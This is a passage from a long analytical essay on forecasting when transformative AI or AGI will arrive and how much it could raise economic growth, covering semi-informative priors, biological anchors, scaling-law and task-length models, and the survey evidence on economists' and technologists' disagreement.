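The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to deliver their full benefits. While firms reorganise around a new technology, they spend heavily on equipment that doesn't yet raise productivity. The economists also argued that AI will need energy, chips and data centres, which take years to build, and that it will arrive while the population is ageing, immigration is falling and trade wars are under way. Some pointed out that no developed economy has sustained growth above 10%.

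Moll and Imas go further and accept that, in theory, automation could cause a growth explosion. An ordinary textbook model will produce one, because labour stops being a bottleneck once machines can replace it. They argue that this needs five things to happen together:

- Firms automate quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending on the things that machines produce, instead of on goods and services that still need people or scarce materials.
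- Firms invest, and somebody has enough money to buy the output.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology then improves explosively.

If each of the five conditions had a 70% chance of being met, independently of the others, all five would be met about 17% of the time. The 70% is an invented figure, and the conditions are probably related, since an AI that can automate research would also help firms automate everything else. Multiplying the individual probabilities would then underestimate the chance that all five are met.

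Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about the size of the economy before choosing a growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, and one that becomes ten times as large in that time grows by 16.6%. Someone who says "15% growth" may not realise that this would make the economy about eight times its present size after 15 years. Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders are generalising from their own workplaces. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year up to and including 2033.

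The argument from slow adoption weakens if AI can manage its own roll-out. But AI would need permission to prescribe drugs and time to build power stations, so the arguments about regulation, construction and what people want to buy would still apply.

### Why technologists expect faster change

Technologists usually begin with trends in what AI can do. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Between 2019 and early 2025, this length doubled roughly every seven months, and Anthropic's staff have seen the trend in their own work. Five more years at that pace would multiply the length by about 380, for example from one hour to more than two months of full-time work. A forecaster who relies on how long past inventions took to spread ignores this trend.

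Technologists also expect AI to speed up its own development. IT之家 reports that the median Anthropic employee thinks AI will be able to do 95% of the work of developing a new AI model by the end of 2030. If better AI does better research, which in turn improves AI, past trends may underestimate future progress. Past technologies such as electric motors would also be a poor guide, because they did not design their own successors.

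Karger and colleagues found that some of the survey's participants made a similar case for growth. Among the fifth of respondents who forecast the highest growth by 2030, many expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh every obstacle. Others doubted that US output would still be a meaningful measure in such a world, or that statisticians would count economic activity in space as American.

Technologists can also appeal to history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, the economist Matt Clancy argued the sceptical side but granted that growth has accelerated before and has sometimes reached double digits. Economists don't usually attribute those episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence, he said, but he thought they were a good reason to see some chance of it happening again. The precedent is limited because the Asian economies that grew so fast were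 catching up by adopting technology that richer countries already had, while a country at the frontier would have to develop new technology to grow at that rate.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that he expects AI to keep improving very quickly but to enter the economy more slowly than people think. His view is close to Moll and Imas's.

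### How assumptions decide the outcome

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). A small model can produce almost that whole range. Suppose AI makes some tasks A times as productive, and those tasks account for a share s of all spending. If nothing else changes, total output is multiplied by

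[(1 − s) + s × A^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are "weak links", meaning that a shortage of one holds back everything else. For example, a hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs nurses and beds. When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1 / [(1 − s) + s/A]. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches A^s. The table assumes that AI makes its tasks 100 times as productive and that the full effect takes 15 years.

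| Share of work that AI speeds up | Output if tasks are weak links (σ = 0.5) | Added growth a year | Output if tasks substitute more easily (σ = 1) | Added growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 0.7% | 1.6 times | 3.1% |
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% | 10 times | 16.6% |
| 90% | 9 times | 16% | 63 times | 32% |
| 99% | 50 times | 30% | 95 times | 36% |

If AI does half of all work and the remaining tasks are weak links, output can at most double, however fast the machines become, because the remaining human work limits the size of the economy. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% matters far more than making the machines faster, which is one reason it matters whether a survey defines its event as "most tasks" or "every task". Disagreement about which row of the table the economy will reach is about AI and how widely firms will use it, while disagreement about σ is about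 economics. Either can change a forecast from ordinary growth to explosive growth.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built a full growth model on the weak-links idea. Machines in the model gradually take over tasks in both research and production, at a pace chosen to match the history of automation in the United States. Output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. Growth eventually explodes, but according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay about the paper, economists might not be able to detect the explosion until some time after 2100.

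Jones also co-wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which supplied the model for the Anthropic survey. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. The extreme scenario assumes that AI can repeatedly improve itself and that businesses adopt it rapidly. In that scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. Output in 2030 is then 32% higher than it would be without AI, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*.

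Jones has thus contributed to one model in which AI adds 4% to output by 2040 and another in which it may add 32% by 2030. He need not have changed his mind, because he and Tonetti assumed that automation would continue to follow its historical pattern, while the extreme scenario assumes that AI breaks it. In the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones writes that AI is probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, but argues that its effect on growth will be modest in the medium term, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains. Cunningham is right that beliefs about AI determine much of the outcome in models like these, but a forecaster still has to choose σ and the speed of adoption. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree about such things even when they assume the same AI.

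For an arrival distribution, the practical consequence is that the forecaster needs a probability for the effects as well as a date for the capability. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in a 2024 review of the arguments, gave roughly even odds to explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. LEAP's median expert gave AGI an 80% chance this century. Combining the two gives 40%, so there would be no median year for explosive growth before 2100, even though there is one for AGI. A sceptic who put the odds of explosive growth at 5% would get 4% from the same AGI forecast. (Both figures are probably too high, because LEAP's AGI does not have to do physical work.)

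### What happened when people argued it out

The Forecasting Research Institute's XPT tested whether rewarding persuasive argument would bring two groups closer together, though the groups were superforecasters and experts rather than technologists and economists. On the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, their medians moved further apart. The superforecasters' median fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the experts' stayed at 25%.

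The institute then ran a smaller and more intensive follow-up with 22 people who disagreed sharply about the danger from AI. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the worried participants were specialists in the subject. The institute paid participants for between 20 and 80 hours of reading, discussion and forecasting, and asked them to look for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The two groups didn't converge. Even one of the most informative events they found would, on average, close only about a twentieth of the gap between them.

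Neither project compared economists with technologists. The XPT's experts included specialists in other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and superforecasters come from many professions. The follow-up focused more on catastrophe than on growth, and its organisers chose people because they disagreed, so they were less likely to converge than an ordinary group. The results are still relevant to the dispute between economists and technologists because many superforecasters, like economists, start from how fast the world has usually changed.

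One explanation is that the two camps started with different beliefs, which shared evidence would be slow to reconcile. If one person gives 15% growth a 25% chance and a sceptic gives it 2.5%, their odds are 1 to 3 and 1 to 39, which differ by a factor of 13. Evidence that both consider four times as likely if such growth is coming as if it isn't would move the first person to 57% and the sceptic to 9%. Both would have reasoned correctly, but their odds would still differ by a factor of 13. To reach the other person's starting point, the sceptic would need evidence 13 times as likely if such growth is coming as if it isn't.

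The explanation that people had different starting beliefs fits what happened, but it leaves open where those beliefs came from. They probably depend on which period of history people start with. Output per person in the United States has grown close to 2% a year for about 150 years, so someone who starts there will find 15% annual growth almost absurd. Someone who starts with the last 10,000 years will see growth speed up many times over, and may think another acceleration quite likely. Neither period is obviously the right one, but people can argue about which better resembles the arrival of AI, so the discussion shouldn't stop at different starting beliefs.

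This explanation doesn't rule out others. People who have defended a view in public may be reluctant to abandon it, and participants had nothing to gain by 2030 from being right about 2100. The explanation also predicts that the camps will move in the same direction when they see the same evidence, but in the XPT the superforecasters halved their estimate while the experts didn't change theirs. Either the two groups interpreted some of the arguments differently, or the superforecasters learned something from each other that the experts already knew.

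## Estimating arrival from cumulative research effort

If starting beliefs explain much of the disagreement, it helps to have one that anyone can derive and check. One way to get it is to count how long people have tried to build AGI without succeeding. AGI here means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses the record of failure so far to estimate how likely AGI is to arrive by a given year. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth launched the field. Each year this person learns only how much research effort and computing power went into AI, and that nobody has built AGI yet.

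A prior is a probability someone holds before looking at particular evidence. Davidson's prior is "semi-informative" because he uses the history of other technologies but ignores what AI can do.

### Deriving the rule

The forecaster treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance p of producing AGI. They start with a probability distribution over p, and each year without AGI shifts it towards lower values.

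The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace spread it evenly between 0 and 1. For AGI, that would have meant a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which nobody should have believed in 1956. Davidson instead lets the forecaster choose f, the chance that the first trial succeeds. In the simplest version, with b = 1/f − 1, the density of belief over p is

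b × (1 − p)^(b − 1).

When f is 1/2, b is 1 and the density is flat, as Laplace had it. For a given p, the chance that n trials all fail is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over the density gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n × b(1 − p)^(b − 1) dp = b / (b + n).

Now suppose that n0 trials have already failed. The chance that the next m fail as well is b / (b + n0 + m) divided by b / (b + n0), or (b + n0) / (b + n0 + m). The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

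m / (1/f − 1 + n0 + m).

Davidson's preferred value for f is about 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years of research and even odds after 299. If the 70 years from 1957 to 2026 have all failed, the chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036 is

10 / (299 + 70 + 10) ≈ 2.6%.

After seventy years of failure, the chance of achieving AGI in the next year has fallen only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. Someone who expected AGI to take centuries should not be much discouraged that it did not arrive in decades.

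The full method has another setting, which controls how quickly failure lowers the forecaster's estimated probability of success. Varying it within the range Davidson finds reasonable has little effect. At f = 1/300, his 2021 estimate for 2036 stays between 3.6% and 4.2%.

### Counting effort instead of years

Counting by calendar year gives 1957, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same weight as 2019, when more than 22,000 published research on it. Davidson's second version therefore defines a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI needs, and because each advance in a field tends to take more work than the last. If the number of researchers grows at a constant percentage rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate, so each year contains the same number of trials, and that number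 is higher when growth is faster.

The chance for a 1% trial has to be consistent with the 1/300 for a year. Davidson assumes that 1/300 suits a typical field, and takes typical growth to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. A year of such growth contains about 4.2 trials, so b becomes about 1,265 instead of 299. AI research has grown faster. Davidson's preferred measure, the number of peer-reviewed papers, rose by about 11% a year over the two decades to 2019, which makes about 10.5 trials a year. If that pace has held since 1956 and continues, 734 trials have failed and another 105 will take place by the end of 2036:

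105 / (1,265 + 734 + 105) ≈ 5.0%.

The chance is nearly double the calendar-year figure. Constant fast growth has a limited effect because it also adds to the count of past failures. At any constant growth rate, this version gives at most 10/80, or 12.5%, for the next ten years. A recent acceleration adds no past failures, but it takes years to raise the running total much. If the number of researchers grew by 11% a year until now and grows by 21% a year from now on, the chance rises to nearly 7%, about the same as with 21% growth throughout.

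The growth rate of research effort is uncertain. Estimates in Davidson's sources ranged from 3% to 21% a year, depending on whether they counted papers or people at conferences, and the sources stop in 2019. Newer counts of papers would be a poorer guide, because the leading companies publish less than they did. If AI systems do a growing share of the research, a count of human researchers will also miss much of the effort.

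*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024. The cost of those runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, so higher spending accounts for most of the growth in computing power, and cheaper computing probably explains much of the rest.

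Davidson's third version defines a trial as a 1% rise in the most computing power anyone has used to train a single system, starting from what $1 bought in 1956. To set the chance per trial, he assumes that five doublings of computing power are equivalent to one doubling of total research effort. The ratio comes from an OpenAI study in which better algorithms cut the computing needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold (about 5.5 doublings) in seven years, while total research effort roughly doubled.

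The arithmetic is easier in tenfold increases, and the rule gives the same answer as long as b is in the same units. Davidson's assumptions make b about 27.3. By 2020 there had been about 17.7 tenfold increases, 11 from cheaper computing and the rest from spending, which had reached $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3. Fourfold growth since then would add 3.6, and another ten years of it would add 6.0:

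6.0 / (27.3 + 21.3 + 6.0) ≈ 11%.

If spending on the largest run stopped growing and computing kept getting cheaper at the same pace, the next ten years would add only 2.2 tenfold increases and the chance would be about 4.4%. Rising investment therefore more than doubles the forecast, to 11%. That figure is on the high side, because extending the 2.4-fold annual trend from GPT-3's cost gives about $0.9 billion for the largest run in 2026 and $5.6 trillion in 2036. It is hard to imagine anyone paying that much unless AI had already transformed the economy. Davidson's cautious case was too low. It had the largest run costing $100 million in 2036, and on the same trend the industry passed that figure around 2024.

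The table shows the results of applying the rule to the ten years from 2027 to 2036 for several values of f, assuming that each year research effort grows by 11% and computing power grows fourfold.

| First-year chance (f) | AGI within the first 100 years | 2027–36, by calendar years | 2027–36, by researcher-years | 2027–36, by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 67% | 7.8% | 10% | 19% |
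| 1/100 | 50% | 5.6% | 8.3% | 17% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 2.6% | 5.0% | 11% |
| 1/1,000 | 9% | 0.9% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 1/3,000 | 3% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

### Davidson's own estimate

Davidson combined the three versions, giving each a starting weight of 30%, and put the other 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights according to the probability each version had given to there being no AGI by 2020. For example, suppose a forecaster in 1956 gave equal weight to f = 1/100 and f = 1/1,000. The chance of 64 straight years without AGI was 99/163, or 61%, under the first value and 94% under the second. Since AGI did not arrive in those years, the weights become 39% and 61%.

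| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The 2036 figures date from 2021 and are now too high by Davidson's own method. He calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate would fall from 8% to 4.6%.

Even in Davidson's high case, the chance of AGI by 2100 is below 50%, so the median year does not fall in this century. LEAP's median expert gave AGI an 80% chance by 2100, four times Davidson's central figure. Part of the gap comes from his assumption that growth in research slows after 2036 and spending on computing levels off. Most of the rest probably comes from LEAP's experts drawing on what they know about AI, which Davidson deliberately left out.

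### Choosing the first-year chance by analogy

The estimate depends mostly on f, and Davidson calls all his arguments for its value fairly weak. He most trusts an analogy with ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists 11 that succeeded, which took a median of 75 years. This would suggest a value as high as 1/50, but the list omits failed projects, so he cautiously prefers 1/300 and treats 1/3,000 as a lower bound.

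AGI can also be compared to inventions that transformed work and society. If there have been only two in history, the yearly chance of AGI should be below about 1 in 130. The comparison with the best data is to mathematical conjectures, which have a roughly 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. But proving a theorem is not much like building AGI, and Davidson considers this comparison the least informative.

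A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a summary posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading or to medicine that extends life indefinitely. Davidson uses other fields like these as a check. Suppose ten fields are each pursuing a transformative technology with f = 1/100 and, like AI, have failed for 70 years. Under the rule, each has a 5.6% chance of success in the next decade, so the expected total is a little over half a breakthrough. Davidson expects fewer than that, so he treats 1/100 as an upper limit. This limit depends on his guess about the number of breakthroughs, and he has little confidence in the exact figure.

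One commenter on the explainer *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* calls the method "useless" because AI research never had a clear first trial. Nobody can say what the first trial was, but the forecaster doesn't need to. Setting f = 1/300 is equivalent to assuming a 25% chance of success in the first century, and a forecaster who counts months instead of years can choose a smaller f that gives the same 25%. It is harder to say whether 25% is right, and a reasonable person could defend 9% or 50%.

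### Choosing the start date

The count of failures also needs a start date, and 1956 is only the most obvious choice. These are Davidson's 2021 estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036, with trials counted in calendar years and a first-trial probability (f) of 1/300.

| Start of the count | Why someone might choose it | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable | 4.8% |
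| 1956 | AI became a field of research | 4.2% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to express reasoning in symbols | 2.3% |
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.2% |

The last row is calculated as if people were as likely to build AGI in a Bronze Age year as in 2020. When Davidson weights each year by the pace of technological progress, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as only 139 modern years, and the chance rises to 3.1%.

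The start date matters little to someone who thought AGI would be hard, because they expected failures, but it matters a good deal to an optimist. With a high f and fast growth in research effort, starting in 2000 instead of 1956 raises Davidson's estimate from 15% to 25%, because it leaves out most of the failures that would have lowered the estimate.

### Whether "no success yet" is all the evidence

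The rule assumes that AGI was as achievable in 1957 as in any later year, which is false. Davidson tested versions in which AGI needs several separate breakthroughs, keeping the chance of AGI over the first century the same. These versions shift probability from the early years to later ones, raising the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% with one breakthrough to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

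These versions don't specify how many breakthroughs remain, and knowing that would change the answer far more. Suppose a forecaster in 2021 knew that three were missing, each unrelated to the others and each with 64 failed years behind it. Even with Laplace's generous f of 1/2, each would have a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. The chance of all three arriving by then would be 0.8%, compared with 20% if only one were missing.

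The method excludes evidence about how close current AI systems are to AGI, and there is now much more of that evidence. In 2021, Davidson expected it to lower the near-term estimates because AI systems were then so far from AGI. AI has improved enormously since, but the method can only lower the yearly chance of AGI after each year without it. When it counts calendar years, the method gives AGI a slightly lower chance in 2027 (1 in 370) than in 2021 (1 in 364), and hardly anyone who has used AI in both years would agree.

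Davidson accepts that the method is of little use when people can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. Engineers forecasting the number of transistors on a chip would extend the trend, not count the years they missed the target. The main dispute is whether AI is now in that position. A technologist would point to the steady growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. A sceptic can reply that nobody knows what length amounts to AGI, so the trend doesn't show how much progress remains. Some models address this by estimating how much computing power AGI requires, but they are only as reliable as that estimate.

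The rule's assumption that no trial has yet succeeded is open to dispute. In the Cybernews survey, more than a fifth of AI researchers said that AGI, on a looser definition, already exists. On their view, the rule can no longer be used to forecast its arrival.

### A starting point

The method is still useful for setting a starting probability before looking at the technology, and for showing how strong the other evidence must be to justify a forecast. Someone who starts at 5% for AGI by 2036 and ends at 50% is claiming that the evidence from AI itself is 19 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. That may be reasonable, given what AI can do, but the forecaster should be able to say which evidence is that strong.

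If effort is measured in calendar years, a probability below 1% that AGI arrives in the next decade requires an f of about 1/1,000 or less. Seventy years of failure are not enough to justify a probability that low. A sceptic also needs either a reason to think that AGI was always likely to take a thousand years or an argument based on what today's systems can't do.

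## Estimating arrival from spending on computing

Davidson's prior leaves out how much computing power transformative AI would need. Other forecasters roughly estimate that amount and work out when a company could afford it. This approach makes the most direct use of investment data, because any change in the spending forecast changes the estimated date.

### The common structure

These models multiply three quantities to get the effective compute that the largest training run can use in a given year:

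effective compute = dollars spent × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

An operation is one arithmetic step on a chip. According to the *Direct Approach Interactive Model* from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, the largest training run of 2023 cost about $61 million, and a dollar bought about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so the run used about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Algorithmic efficiency compares the number of operations needed to train an equally capable system with the number needed in a base year. If new methods need a third as many, efficiency has tripled.

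The forecaster also needs a probability distribution for the requirement, meaning the effective compute that transformative AI would take. Then

chance of arrival by year t = chance that the requirement is no greater than the effective compute in year t.

Powers of ten make the arithmetic easy, because multiplying the quantities means adding their powers. Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI needs a million times the effective compute of today's largest run, which is a gap of 6 powers of ten. The forecaster is very unsure and spreads the probability over a bell curve with a median of 6 and a standard deviation of 3. Effective compute grows by 1.0 power of ten a year, with 0.45 coming from higher spending and 0.55 from cheaper operations and better algorithms. The chance of arrival within t years is

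Φ((1.0 × t − 6) / 3),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The median wait is six years. Four years of growth cover 4 powers of ten, which is two-thirds of a standard deviation short of the median, and Φ(−0.67) is about 25%. If spending stopped growing now, effective compute would grow by only 0.55 a year, and the median wait would rise to 6 / 0.55, or about 11 years.

| Spending on the largest run | Median wait | Within 4 years | Within 10 years |
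|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 2.8-fold a year | 6 years | 25% | 91% |
| Grows for four more years, then stops | 7.6 years | 25% | 67% |
| Stops growing now | 11 years | 10% | 43% |

If spending growth ends after four years, the chance of arrival in the fifth year is about 6%, compared with 12% if it continues. A spending boom therefore shifts probability toward earlier years, and if transformative AI hasn't arrived when the boom ends, the remaining probability is spread over a long period.

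The bell curve also gives a 2% chance that the gap is below zero, which would mean that today's largest run was already big enough. Since it evidently wasn't, the forecaster should remove that 2% and rescale the rest, which lowers the 25% to about 24%.

### Biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of the time. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation it took to produce a brain. She did this in six ways, gave each a weight, and kept 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. The requirements and weights below come from Epoch AI's illustrated summary, *Grokking Bioanchors*.

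| Anchor | What it counts | Median requirement, in operations | Weight | Powers of ten left at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | Already passed |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-like model on tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 3 |
| Genome | Training a model with as many adjustable settings as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 4 |
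| Neural network, medium horizon | Tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 5.5 |
| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 8 |
| Evolution | The activity of all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 12 |

The "horizon" is how much experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it helped. A model that labels photographs can be scored immediately, but one that learns to run research projects might have to finish a project first. Cotra called the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in her estimate.

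She also raised the lifetime anchor tenfold from about 10²⁷, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency and partly because the lower figure implied that systems of the time already had a good chance of being transformative. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode worm.

To estimate how much computation would be available, Cotra assumed that its price would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold, and that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. Together, these assumptions imply that the effective computation available for the largest run would grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

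Cotra's median was 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and a 78% chance by 2100. By 2022 she had moved her median to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The same article gives Epoch AI's estimate that effective compute in the largest runs grows about 10.7-fold a year. The main difference from her forecast is algorithmic efficiency, which has improved far faster than she assumed.

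A rough update keeps Cotra's requirements and uses the newer growth rate. GPT-3, the most advanced system of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Six years of tenfold annual growth bring the largest run to about 10²⁹ operations in 2020 terms, the basis for the last column of the table. The median of the remaining probability is near 10³⁵ operations, about 6 powers of ten higher. At the current pace, the median arrival date would be about 2032 or 2033, which is 20 years earlier than Cotra's forecast, with the same assumptions about the brain.

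### A requirement from scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, replaced the brain with measurements of AI systems. Researchers had found that a language model's error falls predictably as the model and its training data grow. The model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The average error is

L = E + 306 × N^(−0.34) + 411 × D^(−0.28),

where N is the number of adjustable settings in the model, D is the number of tokens in its training data, and E is the error that no model could remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest of the error, L − E, measures how far the model's writing differs from a person's. It is also the average amount of evidence that a perfect judge would get from each token when trying to tell the two apart.

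Epoch AI assumed that AI would be transformative if a human expert needed a very long text to distinguish its scientific writing from a scientist's. Its middle guesses were that the expert would need about 21,000 tokens, or several papers' worth, and that this was 53 times as many as a perfect judge would need. The perfect judge would therefore need about 400 tokens. Reaching odds of nine to one takes log(9) ≈ 2.2 units of evidence, so the judge must collect 2.2 / 400 = 0.0055 units per token. Working backwards through the formula, and counting about 6 × N × D operations for a training run, gives a requirement of about 10³⁴ operations.

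The estimate of 10³⁴ operations is an upper bound, because someone may find a way to produce good reasoning that takes less computing than imitating human text this closely. Epoch AI allowed for that by counting only five-sevenths of the 9 powers of ten between 10²⁵ operations, roughly the size of the largest runs in 2023, and 10³⁴. That lowers the estimate to about 3 × 10³¹ operations, about 6 powers of ten above those runs.

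The approach is less precise than it looks. Halving L − E takes about 90 times as much computation, so small changes in the judge's task greatly change the estimate. Epoch AI polled its own staff to get an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the length of text. That range alone spreads the unadjusted requirement over 13 powers of ten, as wide as the gap between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors.

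Epoch AI let spending grow on trend until it approached a ceiling, using

spending = ceiling × (1 − e^(−trend / ceiling)).

Well below the ceiling, spending follows the trend. When the trend reaches the ceiling, spending is at 63% of the ceiling under the formula, and it then levels off. The 80% range for the ceiling was 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, or about $16 billion to $1.7 trillion for a single training run.

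The model's median arrival year was 2036 when Epoch AI released it in May 2023, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Epoch AI later made several changes, including higher guesses for growth in spending and algorithmic efficiency, which moved the median to 2029, with a 10% chance of arrival by 2025 and a 57% chance by 2030. Since 2025 passed without transformative AI, the same curve implies about a 52% chance by 2030. Epoch AI presents its figures as what would happen if the trends continued, not as its staff's overall view.

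### Letting automation draw in more investment

Cotra and Epoch AI treated spending as a trend that continues regardless of what AI can do. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, kept Cotra's distribution for the computing requirement but made spending respond to progress in AI. He forecasts when AI will be able to do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

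In his best-guess scenario, a run of 10³² operations with 2020 methods produces AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and 10³⁶ produces AI that can do all of them. Once AI can do about 6%, investors and governments "wake up", and the largest run's share of the world's AI computing triples each year until it reaches a limit. Total spending on computing doubles about every three years, and the budget for a single run stops growing at around 1% of world output. Research funding also rises faster, by 17% a year for chips and 25% a year for algorithms.

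Davidson used past data to estimate how much progress research funding produces. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research has yielded about five doublings of operations per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative spending on software research has yielded about 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

AI also starts to do some of the research. If it takes over half of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles research output. Faster research leads to better AI, which automates more research. Better AI also raises output across the economy, which pays for larger training runs.

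Davidson first estimated how long it would take to get from 20% to 100% automation without this feedback. The gap is four powers of ten. Moving chips to the largest training run could cover one of them fairly quickly, and the other three would take about eight years at 0.4 powers of ten a year. In his full simulation, automation cut the time from about 12 years to 5.

Davidson's median date was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he quotes for Cotra's model. This estimate is also outdated. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post by the AI Futures Project, reports that with newer data on computing and algorithms, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI that also covers the wider economy, gives 2034.

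### Anchoring on the length of tasks

The same post introduced the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Its builders argue that tests of AI systems are now a better guide to the requirement than comparisons with the brain. They start from METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, choose the length at which AI could replace a leading company's coding staff, and estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach that length.

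The choice of task length is hard to justify. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wonders whether one-month tasks would be enough or whether 100-year tasks would be needed. It also matters whether each doubling of task length is as hard as the last. If AI can now do eight-hour tasks and takes four months to reach 16-hour tasks, reaching 32-hour tasks may take more or less than another four months.

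| Length needed, in working time | If every doubling takes four months | If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 18 months | 15 months |
| One year | 32 months | 23 months |
| 100 years | 58 months | 31 months |

If the doublings keep getting shorter at this rate, infinitely many of them would take only 40 months in total. The AI Futures forecasters lean towards such a curve because they expect AI eventually to outperform people on tasks of any length, which a steady trend would never produce. Replacing this assumption with a steady trend and keeping Kokotajlo's other inputs delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing this one parameter can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

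The AI Futures forecasters assume that spending, chip production, energy and the supply of researchers will hold back growth in computing power, and they count the computing used for experiments as well as for training. Both are changes from an earlier version, and each made the forecast about a year later. The model covers the automation of coding, then of research judgement, such as choosing which experiments to run, and then the period after AI has replaced human researchers. Computing power matters in each stage, because even a company with unlimited automated coders would have to wait for its experiments to run.

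In December 2025, the model's median date for an automated coder was 2029 with Kokotajlo's inputs and late 2030 with Lifland's. Both then chose later dates, 2030 and mid-2032, partly to allow for mistakes in the model. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would not arrive by 2085. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, and both forecasters have since revised their dates again.

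The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR built a version with eight to see whether the result depended on the complexity. He assumes that the odds of AI being able to do a given research task rise with effective compute, roughly with its cube root in the middle of his range. If AI could do 40% of the tasks in January 2026, the odds were 0.67. For AI to do 99% of them, the odds must rise to 99, a factor of about 150. That takes 150³, or 3.4 million, times as much effective compute. Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year and the increase takes about six years.

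Kwa's full simulation also gives a median of 2032. This agreement is some evidence that the AI Futures Model's result doesn't depend on its extra detail, though Kwa took many of his parameter values from existing models and describes them as educated guesses. His model leaves out the wider economy and takes the growth of computing power as an input, with growth slowing after 2029.

### Where the inputs stand

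Companies rarely publish the cost of a training run, but they report their capital spending. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the four largest spenders' own forecasts for 2026.
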